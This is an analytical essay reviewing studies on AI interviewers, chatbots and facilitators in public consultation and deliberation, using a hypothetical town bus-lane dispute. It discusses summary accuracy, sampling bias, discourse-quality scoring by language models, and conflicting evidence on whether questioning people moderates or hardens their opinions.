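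This kind of error could easily mislead a council. If the summary lists parking first and the junction fourth, councillors will probably assume that more residents care about parking. But a language model may have put parking first because a few people wrote about it at length, or because people usually mention it when they discuss bus lanes.

Noveck wants readers to be able to trace a summary back to the evidence, as Team Mirai's citations allow. This protects well against invented reasons, but it does little to stop a summary from misstating how common each reason was, because a quotation shows only that somebody gave the reason. Ten quotations about parking could come from the only ten people who mentioned it or be selected from two thousand.

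The council could estimate the proportions by having staff read a random sample. If they read 200 of the 10,000 interviews and find that 30 mention parking, the true share is probably between 10% and 20%. Two people could read 200 interviews in about a week, and if a summary implied that most residents were worried about parking, the readers would know the summary was wrong. A sample is much less useful for finding rare reasons. If only ten residents in 10,000 know that the lane would block a fire station's exit, the sample has about an 82% chance of missing all ten. A model that searches every interview has a better chance of finding them, and the quotations would let the council check what those residents said.

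### Who takes part

Even a perfect summary describes only the people who took part. Suppose the town has 10,000 adults, and 1,000 of them park on the main road. If 40% of those who park there and 5% of everyone else accept the council's invitation, the council will receive 400 interviews from the first group and 450 from the second, so nearly half the interviews will come from a tenth of the town's adults. Team Mirai has this problem because it recruits participants by posting links on social media, and the problem is a large part of Anno's case against counting participants.

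The council could invite a random sample instead, though many people would decline. It could also give less weight to overrepresented groups, but that works only if it knows who belongs to them and if the members who answered resemble those who didn't. Anonymous participation makes both remedies harder and cheating easier. Szabados warns that bots could distort the results of Közhang, which won't require registration.

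Using AI may discourage some people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population. Each person read about six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to an AI and three to humans, and asked after each description how interested the person would be in taking part. Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, and ratings of the discussion's quality were 0.29 points lower. These differences are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations.

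However, the average combines different reactions. People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI minded little or not at all, while people who were wary of it were noticeably less willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that this divide doesn't match familiar ones, such as education. A council that corrected its sample for age and schooling could still be missing the residents who distrust AI, which would be worst in a consultation about AI itself. It would be unlikely to notice unless it asked people about their views on AI.

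Respondents were especially reluctant to have an AI summarise contributions, organise arguments or combine opinions, the jobs researchers consider most promising for it. They minded AI fact-checkers much less. But they were only reading descriptions, and in early 2025 few could have tried such a system. People who use one may like it better, as participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did, but first they have to agree to take part. Offering a human interviewer or a paper form to anyone who prefers one would cost more but avoid much of this problem.

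### Letting people correct the result

Participants are well placed to notice when a system has misunderstood them. In the moral graph trial, they could edit their own values cards. In the losers' consent study, interviewees could see on a map which of their excerpts others would hear, and could click "Disagree with prediction?" to change their position. Some feared that an AI might change their words or distort their meaning, and one wanted to check its summaries against the transcripts. The original recordings helped with these concerns because listeners heard the person's own words instead of a paraphrase.

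Such corrections have limits, since Barari and colleagues found that people tend to approve whatever a chatbot says about them. Even if 10,000 residents each approve their own record, the summary of all the records can still be badly wrong, so the council would also have to send them the draft summary and ask what is missing. The criticism round in the Habermas Machine does roughly this for a group of five. Asking for criticism creates a new difficulty, because people with unusual views have the most to complain about. In the experiments, the first statements gave minority opinions about their proportional weight, but the revised ones gave them more.

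Noveck also asks for a clear connection between what a government hears and what it decides. Anno concluded something similar after visiting Taiwan, where use of a government consultation platform had declined. He told Schneier and Sanders that people tire of taking part unless they can see that it leads to something. The council could publish its response to each finding, including those it rejects. If it told Rosa that it had rejected the reserved bays because delivery lorries need the space, she could reply that the lorries only come before eight in the morning.

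## Questions asked before a group discussion

The council could invite twenty residents to discuss the bus lane in one room and have an AI question each of them beforehand, instead of combining 10,000 private interviews. The questions might lead Rosa to think of the reserved bays while she is still at home. She could then propose them early in the meeting, and Henrik could say whether they would get in the way of a longer lane.

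### Deliberation within

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), argues that much of deliberation happens inside each person's head. His starting problem is that millions of people can't all discuss something together. *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* (Ralston, 2010) explains why he rejects two common solutions. If a small sample deliberates for everyone, nobody can be sure that the whole population would have reached the same conclusion. If everyone speaks up in public instead, officials may not listen, and the result is what Goodin describes as "everyone a voice but no one a hearing".

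In *Reflective Democracy* (2003), Goodin therefore wants people to do part of the weighing alone, by imagining themselves in the position of people they have heard or read about and considering what those people would say about the proposal. Rosa could do this with a passenger whose bus never gets through the junction on time. Goodin means this "deliberation within" to add to group discussion, not to replace it.

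Some evidence suggests that private reflection before a group discussion matters. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. But this was a single jury, and the jurors were learning new facts as well as reflecting, so the change can't all be attributed to private reflection.

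Imagined opponents are also easy to beat in an argument. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people readily find reasons for their own side, Rosa's imaginary passenger may give up much sooner than a real one would. A questioner could make her take the passenger more seriously and help her work out what she wants before she has to explain it to strangers.

### Twenty residents in Ota City

Shutaro Aoyama, who helped build Team Mirai's manifesto chatbot, thinks this second job is more urgent. In *People Don't Know What They Want*, he describes helping collect 30,000 opinions on urban policy in Tokyo in 2024. Typical entries were "Lower taxes" and "School lunches should be better." He concluded that a million more would not have helped, because people often lack a position precise enough to negotiate with. He attributes this to the difficulty of turning a dissatisfaction into something they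 can compare with alternatives, rather than to ignorance or apathy. Most democratic processes are designed as if people had already done that work.

His first example is his own company, where he and his cofounders argued for most of a week about a dashboard's design. Each then spent about ten minutes alone answering questions from the company's software. They found they agreed on nearly everything except whether clarity or efficiency should take priority when the two conflict, and they settled what remained in twenty minutes.

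The more important test took place in Ota City, a shrinking manufacturing town north of Tokyo, where twenty residents met to discuss support for families with children. The city already provided free school lunches, medical care for children and nappies, so the residents had to consider whether it was spending the money well. Before the meeting, each resident answered about fifteen questions on a phone. Some were yes-or-no questions, and others were open questions that an AI wrote in response to earlier answers. For example, it could ask someone who liked free lunches but worried about their quality whether they would rather keep the lunches as they were or pay a small charge for better food.

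The answers showed that some residents thought the quality of the lunches had fallen and others didn't. At the meeting, the facilitator, Maeda, showed everyone the combined results. When a mother in her fifties said that the quality had clearly got worse, he asked whether that was a fact or an impression. She thought about it and said it was an impression and she wasn't sure she had evidence. According to Aoyama, the residents then stopped exchanging slogans and began to ask what they actually knew. They finished with three concrete proposals that took account of trade-offs.

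This is a builder's own account of his product, and it has no comparison group. The questions may have helped, but so may the display of the results or Maeda's skill. The exchange that Aoyama says changed the meeting began with a question from Maeda, not from the AI. The mother had already gone through the questions on her phone and still arrived sure that the lunches were worse. The think tank that organised the meeting has run assemblies in more than eighty municipalities, so it could test whether the questions help by using them in only some assemblies.

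### Seven minutes with a chatbot

In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT published a test of Revel and Pénigaud's reflective elicitation with 1,173 people in the United States. Each person read a short, neutral introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes in one of three ways.

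One group talked to a chatbot. Another wrote answers to three questions on their own: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue. The chatbot group saw the same questions, so the main difference was whether participants got replies. The third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again and joined two others from the same condition for a ten-minute text discussion. There were 391 of these groups of three, each with a supporter and an opponent of the policy where possible.

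The researchers told the chatbot not to persuade or interview people. It could ask once for the main consideration behind a view, but could not keep asking for more reasons on the same side. It could also ask how the policy would work in practice or bring up one opposing consideration. It was not to praise or criticise anyone's position or try to make it more moderate. Rosa's interviewer, by contrast, had to find out everything the council might need to know.

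### How to score a discussion

To compare the discussions, the researchers used a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, designed for use in many kinds of political discussion. It draws on Jürgen Habermas's view that people in a discussion should justify their claims, consider the common good, respect one another and look for agreement. In the online version, each relevant message gets seven scores:

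| Category | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good or to helping the worst off |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative about those affected | 2: says something positive |
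| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: offers a compromise on the issue |

If Rosa writes "No bus lane", she gets 0 for level of justification. "No bus lane, because of the parking" would probably get 1, since she gives a reason but doesn't connect it to her conclusion. She would get 2 if she explained that the lane removes the only parking spaces her mother can walk to. If she added that Henrik is right about the junction and suggested reserved bays as a compromise, she would also score well in the last two categories.

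Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index, although Habermas considers it essential, because coders can't see what a speaker really wants. Bram, the councillor with a motive to lie about the buses, might therefore score as well as an honest colleague. The other categories are easier to observe. Two of the index's creators separately scored 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate and agreed on 91.5% of their judgments overall and on 73% for level of justification.

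In the experiment by Li and colleagues, groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written alone (d = 0.27). Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.23 points per message (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.39). For comparison, four participants quoted in the paper had average scores between 3.8 and 7.4. The chatbot groups seemed better at justifying their views, respecting counterarguments and seeking compromise, but each of these gains over the video groups could, on its own, be due to chance.

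Two quoted participants show what a better score can look like. Both strongly opposed facial recognition on privacy grounds. The one who wrote alone noted that it might help find criminals and missing people, but in the group discussion raised only dangers, such as mistaken identity and police abuse. The chatbot had asked the other how a supporter would answer the privacy objection. That participant told the group about these uses, then explained why the risks still mattered more. Both were just as opposed at the end. The researchers chose the pair as an illustration, but it suggests that the chatbot may help people use an argument they could have thought of themselves.

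In the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, the chatbot's advantage over the video was d = 0.38. In the other 88 groups it was close to zero, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an advantage as large as in the 303. If the difference is real, it may be because people who already agree have few counterarguments to respect and little to compromise on. The topic could also explain it, since most of the 88 groups were discussing public broadcasting.

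### A language model as the judge

Google's Gemma 4, the same language model that had run the chatbot, was the only scorer for most of these discussions. It was not shown which condition a message came from. But people who had just talked to the chatbot for seven minutes may have picked up some of its phrases, and a model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own.

In Li and colleagues' checks, Gemma gave nearly the same group scores when it repeated the task, and another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar ones (a correlation of 0.88). These checks show that the scoring is consistent, but related models may share the same biases. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), which uses language models to write and apply scoring guides for discussions, treats agreement between models as a sign that a guide is clear and objective. That seems too generous, because models trained on much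 the same text can make the same mistake.

Human raters provide a better check. Three people scored each of 108 messages, and their combined total scores correlated at 0.70 with Gemma's. Agreement was much weaker in some categories, and there was almost none for respect for groups (0.05), partly because most messages get the same score in that category. Random errors would affect all three conditions equally and make a real difference harder to detect. A bias towards people who had talked to the chatbot would be more serious, and 108 messages are too few to rule it out. Human raters who didn't know the conditions could settle this by scoring a few thousand messages.

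### When opinions moved

The chatbot didn't change people's opinions more than the other activities did, but it changed them sooner:

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between support, neutrality and opposition before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
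| Average change from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

During the discussion, people who had watched the video changed their ratings more than those who had talked to the chatbot (0.70 points against 0.55). Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefit of a group discussion in advance, much as Goodin's theory would predict. Some of the change is noise, since 17% of people changed their rating after watching a video about something else.

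The researchers take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people, and the direction of change did not differ between conditions either. This is reassuring for a council that interviews residents and then holds a discussion, but less so for one that goes straight to a vote, because before the discussion the chatbot group's opinions had changed the most.

Writing alone had two effects that the chatbot did not. The writers rated their own understanding of the policy lower than people who had watched the video (d = −0.20), and about 42% of them admitted to a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of those who talked to the chatbot. This did not detectably improve their discussions. Their opinions were also slightly more extreme (further from the midpoint of the scale, d = 0.14), though this was one of many comparisons and the difference had disappeared by the end. Whether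 a group agreed from the start mattered more. In groups that did, opinions became clearly more extreme whatever the members had done beforehand, while in divided groups they hardly did.

### Preparing people to disagree

Group members' opinions also moved closer together during the discussion, most of all when they had used the chatbot beforehand. That is probably welcome when the topic is a bus lane, but it may be the wrong goal when the topic is abortion. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, present a prototype called CONSIDER for conflicts in which both sides have coherent but incompatible values and often see their position as part of who they are. They object to counting a move towards the middle as success, because someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, but may also be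 tired or have deferred to an AI that sounded confident.

They rely instead on John Stuart Mill's case for taking opposing views seriously. The other side may be right, or partly right. Even if it is entirely wrong, arguing with it helps you understand your own view, which otherwise becomes a habit you can't explain. People can benefit in all three ways without reaching agreement.

In CONSIDER, the user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified. The user answers a language model's questions about what they believe, why, and how strongly, then confirms or corrects its summary. A second model uses the summary to create an opponent with its own values and commitments, and a third argues from that position while trying to identify whether the dispute is about facts or values. Other models then analyse the conversation for the user.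 The designers fix the opponent's position in advance because language models tend to drift towards agreeing with the user.

The summary is a weak point even after the user confirms it, because people in Barari and colleagues' survey readily approved a chatbot's account of their answers. If the summary is wrong, the opponent will attack a view the user doesn't hold.

Li and colleagues told their chatbot not to raise one objection after another, because this can make people defensive, whereas CONSIDER's purpose is sustained opposition. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that CONSIDER could harden people's convictions or turn the conversation into a contest. They also worry that people will come to prefer arguing with a machine, which has no social consequences, to arguing with one another. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but its makers have not yet tested whether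 it helps people understand their own values or talk to real opponents.

### An AI inside the discussion

An AI can also take part in the meeting itself, as Maeda did in Ota City. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three strangers tried to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they had to pool what they knew to find the best one. Groups often fail at this because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

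In two of the three conditions, a language model followed the chat. When it judged that it could help, it summarised the discussion, encouraged a quiet member to speak, or argued for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it did not have the right answer. It wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately.

Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did, whether its messages were shared or private. Groups that received shared messages revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the AI. Groups that received private messages revealed 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement in choices may have come from persuading a last dissenter rather than from working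 out the answer, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI were more often unanimous.

People preferred the shared facilitator, and some of those with private ones disliked that each member got different messages. A council would also have good reason to choose the shared version, since residents could see whether it treated everyone alike.

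A meeting about the bus lane would resemble this task in that residents may know different facts. One may know that the delivery lorries only come before eight, and another that the lane would block the fire station's exit. An AI that got both of them to speak would improve the decision. But once everyone has the facts, Rosa and Henrik may still want different things, and then there is no correct choice. A facilitator that makes groups more unanimous could simply be pressuring whichever of them is outnumbered. Córdova and colleagues compared the AI only with having no facilitator, so it is unclear whether it would do as well as someone like Maeda.

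## Whether being asked for reasons changes opinions

After an interviewer spends ten minutes asking Rosa why she opposes the bus lane, she may oppose it less, more, or as much as before. This matters because the council could mistake opinions that its questions produced for opinions that residents already held. Theorists have good arguments for each outcome, and experiments have not settled the matter.

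### Reflection, self-justification or no change

The hopeful prediction is that reflection moderates people. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, derives it from the work of the political scientist John Zaller, who argues that people rarely have finished opinions ready for a pollster. They quickly recall one or two considerations and average them. If each consideration is a random draw with variance $\sigma^2$, an opinion $V$ that averages $J$ of them has the variance

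$$\text{Var}(V)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J}$$

Suppose the considerations Rosa might recall typically lie 2 points from their average on a scale from 0 to 10. If she answers from one consideration, her rating will typically be 2 points from that average, but if she answers from four, it will typically be 1 point away, because the typical distance is divided by the square root of the number of considerations. People who recall more considerations should therefore give steadier answers, and fewer of them should choose an extreme answer because of the one thing they happened to remember. Some of what they recall may also favour the other side.

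The rival theory, which Mercier and Sperber share, is that people react first and find reasons afterwards. If so, asking for reasons should change an opinion very little, because the reasons never produced it. Asking could also strengthen the opinion. If Rosa dislikes the lane and thinks of five arguments, all against it, she may decide that she should oppose it more strongly.

The second theory is harder to refute, since it allows for both hardening and no change. Only clear moderation would count against it.

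### Extremity and disagreement

For a scale with midpoint $m$, the change in a person's extremity is the distance from the midpoint afterwards minus the distance before:

$$\Delta E=|x_{\text{after}}-m|-|x_{\text{before}}-m|$$

Extremity is a rating's distance from the midpoint of the scale, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. If Rosa's rating of the lane falls from 2 to 1, her extremity rises from 2 to 3, a change of +1. If her rating rises from 2 to 6, the change in extremity is zero, although she has switched sides.

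A group can become more extreme while its members disagree less. Suppose ten residents rate the lane from −3 to 3, and eight choose 0 while two choose 3. After an interview, the eight move up to 1 and the two move down to 2. Their average distance from the midpoint has doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, but their average distance from the group's mean has fallen from 0.96 to 0.32. Researchers call both quantities "polarization", so two studies can report opposite effects without contradicting each other.

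### Asking people why

Blumenau measured disagreement in a UK survey. In January 2022, 3,010 people gave their views on four of six issues: unemployment support, the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage, zero-hours contracts (jobs with no guaranteed hours), transgender rights and offensive speech. A random half first had to think carefully about each issue and write down as many reasons for their view as possible. Everyone then chose one of five policy options, ordered from one end of the debate to the other. In May and June, 2,545 of them repeated the exercise, and 1,438 new people took part.

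Giving reasons made almost no difference. In January, the average distance of an answer from the group's mean was the same in both halves (difference 0.000, 95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.033). The difference was 0.016 when the same people repeated the exercise and 0.024 among the newcomers, and chance could explain both. Other measures of polarization led to the same conclusion.

People who gave reasons did not hold steadier opinions from one survey to the next. In the original sample, their answers across different issues were slightly more consistently left-wing or right-wing, but this did not happen among the newcomers.

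Blumenau offers evidence that the task made people think. Those who had to give reasons typically spent 69 seconds on an issue before choosing an option, compared with 6 seconds for the others. They typically wrote between 15 and 22 words, and their reasons were relevant. The result therefore counts against Goodin's hope that private reflection could achieve much of what public discussion does. It is weaker evidence against Zaller's broader idea that reasons produce opinions, because people may recall the same reasons every time.

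But a minute of writing is not an interview, because nobody asks about what people have written. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested what follow-up questions add. In December 2024, they asked 2,243 people in the United States about two issues: whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. They randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions:

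| Condition | What people did |
|---|---|
| Rating only | Rated each policy on a seven-point scale |
| Rating, then "why" | Rated each policy, then answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Rating, then AI | Rated each policy, then answered an AI interviewer's follow-up questions |
| AI, then rating | Talked to the AI interviewer first, then rated each policy |
| AI only | Talked to the AI interviewer without rating the policies |

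Everybody rated the policies at the end of the survey, after some questions about personality and politics. People in the first four conditions had already rated them once, so the researchers could see who had changed their answer.

On average, people gave the AI interviewer 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than they gave in answer to the fixed question, and they used more than twice as many words. After the AI interview, the share of people who changed their rating of the policy was 13 percentage points higher on immigration and 8 points higher on tariffs than among people who had only rated the policies. After the fixed question, it was 6 points higher on immigration and 3 points higher on tariffs, though the tariff difference could be due to chance.

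These changes tended to be away from the midpoint. The next table shows how much more extremity increased than it did among people who had only rated the policies, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| AI follow-up | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |
| Fixed "why" question | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |

The 0.02 is probably a misprint for something closer to zero, because the other estimates all lie near the middle of their intervals. If so, the tariff result is only barely statistically significant.

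The effects are tiny. A person's extremity could change by −3 to 3, and an average increase of 0.064 is equivalent to about 6 more people in every 100 moving one step towards an extreme. Compared with the fixed question, the AI added only 0.007 on immigration and 0.021 on tariffs, much less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Austin and colleagues, whose paper is a preliminary draft, present the hardening mainly as an effect of AI interviewing, but their numbers fit equally well with the simpler idea that any request to explain an answer hardens it slightly.

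The shift was larger among people who talked to the AI before giving any rating. Their support for letting undocumented immigrants stay was 0.35 points higher than in the other groups (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), or about 0.18 standard deviations. There was no such effect on tariffs. An interview can therefore move a group's average in one direction, even when its designers want it to be neutral. If the council asks residents to rate the lane before the interview, it will at least have a record of their original opinions.

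The AI interviewer probably did not cause these shifts by openly arguing with people. Austin and colleagues had a language model check the transcripts for misconduct, and it flagged pushback against people's opinions in about 5% of the interviews. Many of those cases were ordinary requests for examples or more detail. The AI broke an instruction in about half of the interviews, but nearly always by asking two questions at once. A subtler slant, such as asking more about humanitarian reasons than about legal ones, would be harder to detect.

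### Socratic questions and people at the extremes

Enríquez, one of the makers of the DELIBERATION.IO platform, found something close to the opposite. The working paper *Beyond argumentation* (October 2025) reports two experiments on the platform with 5,000 participants in total. The first was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Its registered design, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), has five conditions:

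- In the Socratic dialogue, a language model asks open questions about the participant's argument and offers no answers or opinions of its own.
- For the reflective paragraph, participants write four or five sentences in support of their view, without help from an AI.
- In the emotion condition, a language model asks how they feel about the issue and helps them to calm down.
- In the grammar condition, a language model corrects the participant's language and ignores the argument.
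- The last group waits for two minutes.

Participants marked their position on a slider from −5 to 5. Those with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after the reflective paragraph, the emotion condition or the grammar correction. The second experiment compared the Socratic dialogue with grammar correction alone, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID. Participants with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and gave more money across party lines, which suggests that the change was not limited to their slider ratings.

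Enríquez's comparison groups are very important because extreme answers can become more moderate by chance. Someone who starts at 5, the top of the scale, can only move down, so any change looks like moderation. Even if answers only varied at random, people who started at either end of the scale would move toward the middle on average, a pattern called regression to the mean. But this would also happen to people with extreme opinions who only had their grammar corrected, so the additional moderation after Socratic questions needs another explanation.

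Enríquez finds in the transcripts that people who moderated their views had considered more perspectives other than their own, but had not produced better arguments. Considering other perspectives may have moderated their views, though people who were already softening for some other reason might also be more willing to mention what the other side thinks.

The effect was largest for abortion. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their opinion at the start, who readily follow political leaders, or who had little contact with supporters of the other party. This fits the earlier research, in which analysing reasons changed attitudes only among people who knew little about politics. A month later, only part of the effect remained, and it had hardly spread to issues the dialogue had not covered.

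### Who supplies the other side's arguments

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared hearing the other side's case from a chatbot with making that case oneself. Of the 527 American Republicans and Democrats in the study, 469 argued with a chatbot. It opened with a provocative remark about an issue such as voting by mail, and the participant had to disagree. In half of the conditions, assigned at random, the chatbot took the opposite view to the participant's, so participants defended what they believed. In the other half, it took the participant's own view, so they had to argue against it.

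People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than those who played devil's advocate (d = 0.20). Their affective polarization, the gap between how favourably people judge their own side and their opponents, also fell more (d = 0.21). Research on classroom debates had led the researchers to expect a larger change in the devil's advocates, who would have to persuade themselves.

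The likely explanation is that the devil's advocates spent the conversation, typically about 16 minutes, reading a fluent defence of what they already thought. Those who defended their own view read the chatbot's best arguments for the opposing one. This fits Mercier and Sperber's claim that people judge other people's arguments more carefully than they produce their own, although Zhu and colleagues did not set out to test it.

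The other 58 participants wrote an essay alone, some for their own view and some against it. Defending one's view to the chatbot produced a larger shift towards the other side than defending it in an essay (d = 0.43). Playing devil's advocate with the chatbot produced no larger shift than doing so in an essay. Both comparisons are uncertain because so few participants wrote essays. Of the participants asked to play devil's advocate with the chatbot, 17% never argued against their own view, which probably made the exercise look less effective than it is.

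The chatbot tried to win the debate with some participants and sought common ground with others. This choice of approach mattered less than which side the chatbot took. It made no clear difference when people defended their own view, but people playing devil's advocate showed a larger fall in affective polarization (d = 0.26) when the chatbot sought common ground.

People who defended their own view did not soften on three other issues that the conversation left out. Their more favourable view of opponents had also worn off two weeks later, when the participants who returned were given a new topic to discuss. Compared with essay writing, defending one's view to the chatbot lowered support for democratic norms (d = 0.35). This drop is hard to interpret because 44% of the initial answers were already at the maximum and could not rise.

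Devil's advocates may have gained something later, since their general tendency to imagine other people's points of view rose slightly during the two-week break. Zhu and colleagues rightly treat this as a hypothesis for future work, because they did not plan the analysis in advance and had only ten essay writers for comparison.

*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,035 participants, in which chatbots argued against people's most polarized political views. In both experiments, people's views on the issue they discussed became less polarized.

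People may not need a conversation to change their opinions. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) describes an experiment on immigration policy with 838 people. Some talked to a persuasive AI, some talked to humans who had a financial incentive to persuade them, and some read a fixed text. All three groups moved closer to moderate positions, and Walter detected no difference in persuasiveness between the AI, the humans and the text. The shifts are relative to people's own earlier answers, so regression to the mean could account for part of them. Still, if a fixed text works about as well as a conversation, the arguments probably change opinions more than the questions do.

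### Asking how instead of why

An interviewer might be able to moderate people's opinions by asking them to explain how a policy would work, without offering arguments. This idea relies on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand things. Rosa may be sure that the lane wouldn't help the buses. But if the interviewer asked her to describe, step by step, what happens to a bus between her mother's flat and the junction, she might find that she doesn't know where the delays happen.

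In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues reported two experiments in which people who had to explain in detail how policies work became less confident that they understood them and more moderate in their attitudes. In the second experiment, other people listed their reasons for favouring or opposing a policy instead, and this did not have the same effects. The finding seemed to suggest that designers should ask people how a policy works rather than why they favour or oppose it.

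Fernbach's finding that explaining a policy moderates people's views has not held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 people. None of the key effects was statistically significant. People said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, so the illusion of understanding seems real, but their positions were as extreme as before. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one other attempt, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, which it records as also having failed.

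Crawford and Ruscio reproduced an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. Austin and colleagues measured a slight effect in the same direction.

A "how" question could still be useful to the council, because someone who has just noticed a gap in their knowledge may be more willing to read the traffic study. But the question is unlikely to make anyone's opposition milder.

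### Why the results conflict

The main results look like this:

| Study | What people did | Compared with | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenau | Wrote reasons before answering | Answering only | No detectable change in disagreement |
| Austin and colleagues | Answered, then explained themselves to an AI | Answering only | Slightly more extreme |
| Enríquez | Answered an AI's Socratic questions | Grammar correction and other tasks | Extreme positions became more moderate |
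| Zhu and colleagues | Defended their view against an AI | Playing devil's advocate with an AI | Larger move towards the other side |
| Crawford and Ruscio | Explained how a policy works | Mainly listing reasons | No detectable change in extremity |

The best-supported explanation is that people moderate their opinions when they meet the other side's arguments. Zhu and colleagues chose at random which side the chatbot would argue, and people softened their opinions more when it argued against them. This explanation would also account for why Blumenau and Austin and colleagues found no moderation, since they asked people only about their own reasons.

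Enríquez's result fits less well, because the Socratic chatbot had instructions not to offer opinions. Its questions may have led people to think of the other side for themselves. But bringing up the other side does not always make people's views more moderate. The chatbot in Google DeepMind's experiment could raise one opposing consideration, but it only made people change their ratings earlier, without moving the ratings in any particular direction. Perhaps people have to spend a while working through an opposing argument, but no experiment has varied how long they do so.

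The studies probably conflict partly because they used different comparison conditions. If writing a defence of a view hardens it slightly, Socratic questions will seem to moderate opinions when compared with writing a reflective paragraph, even if the questions have no effect. In the DeepMind experiment, people who wrote alone became slightly more extreme than people who watched a video. But the writers in Blumenau's study did not become more polarized, and the hardening in the Ohio State data is too small to make the questions seem more than slightly moderating. The group that waited for two minutes in Enríquez's first experiment would be a cleaner comparison, because people who only wait don't write a defence of their view.

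Enríquez also focused on people who started with extreme views, while Austin and colleagues averaged over everyone, so they could both be right. Suppose 40 of 100 residents start at the ends of the scale and the other 60 start nearer the middle. If 10 of the 40 move one step inwards and 16 of the 60 move one step outwards, the 40 become more moderate on average, but average extremity across all 100 rises by (16 − 10)/100 = 0.06, about as much as on immigration in the Ohio State experiment.

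This is still a guess. Austin and colleagues checked whether their effects depended on traits such as age, education, party and personality. Of 588 comparisons, 22 (3.7%) were statistically significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. They did not check people's starting positions, but the same data could show whether people with extreme views and people with moderate views moved in opposite directions.

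Enríquez randomly assigned people to Socratic questions or a reflective paragraph, and on gun regulation the questions moderated extreme positions more than the paragraph did. It is less clear why the Socratic chatbot moderated people's views when the Ohio State interviewer did not. A plausible explanation is that the interviewer was told to probe for the specific reasons behind an opinion, which encourages people to build up their case, while Socratic questions encourage them to examine it. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of chatbot on the same issue with the same kind of participants.

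People may also defend a view harder once they have committed to it. In the Ohio State experiment, those who became more extreme had rated the policies before explaining themselves, whereas Blumenau's participants gave their reasons first and had no earlier answer to defend. The Swedish experiments with altered answers also suggest this, since people who defended an answer moved further towards it than people who only read it out. But commitment can't be the whole explanation, because Enríquez's experiments also measured people's positions beforehand, and those with extreme views still moderated.

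The effects seem to differ from issue to issue. In Blumenau's survey, giving reasons slightly increased disagreement over unemployment support and slightly reduced it over the top rate of tax, though the survey was large enough to detect only big effects on any single issue. The Ohio State interviewer shifted the average opinion on immigration but not on tariffs. Enríquez notes that abortion, where Socratic questions had the largest effect, was also the issue on which the two parties agreed most at the start. With only three issues, that could easily be a coincidence.

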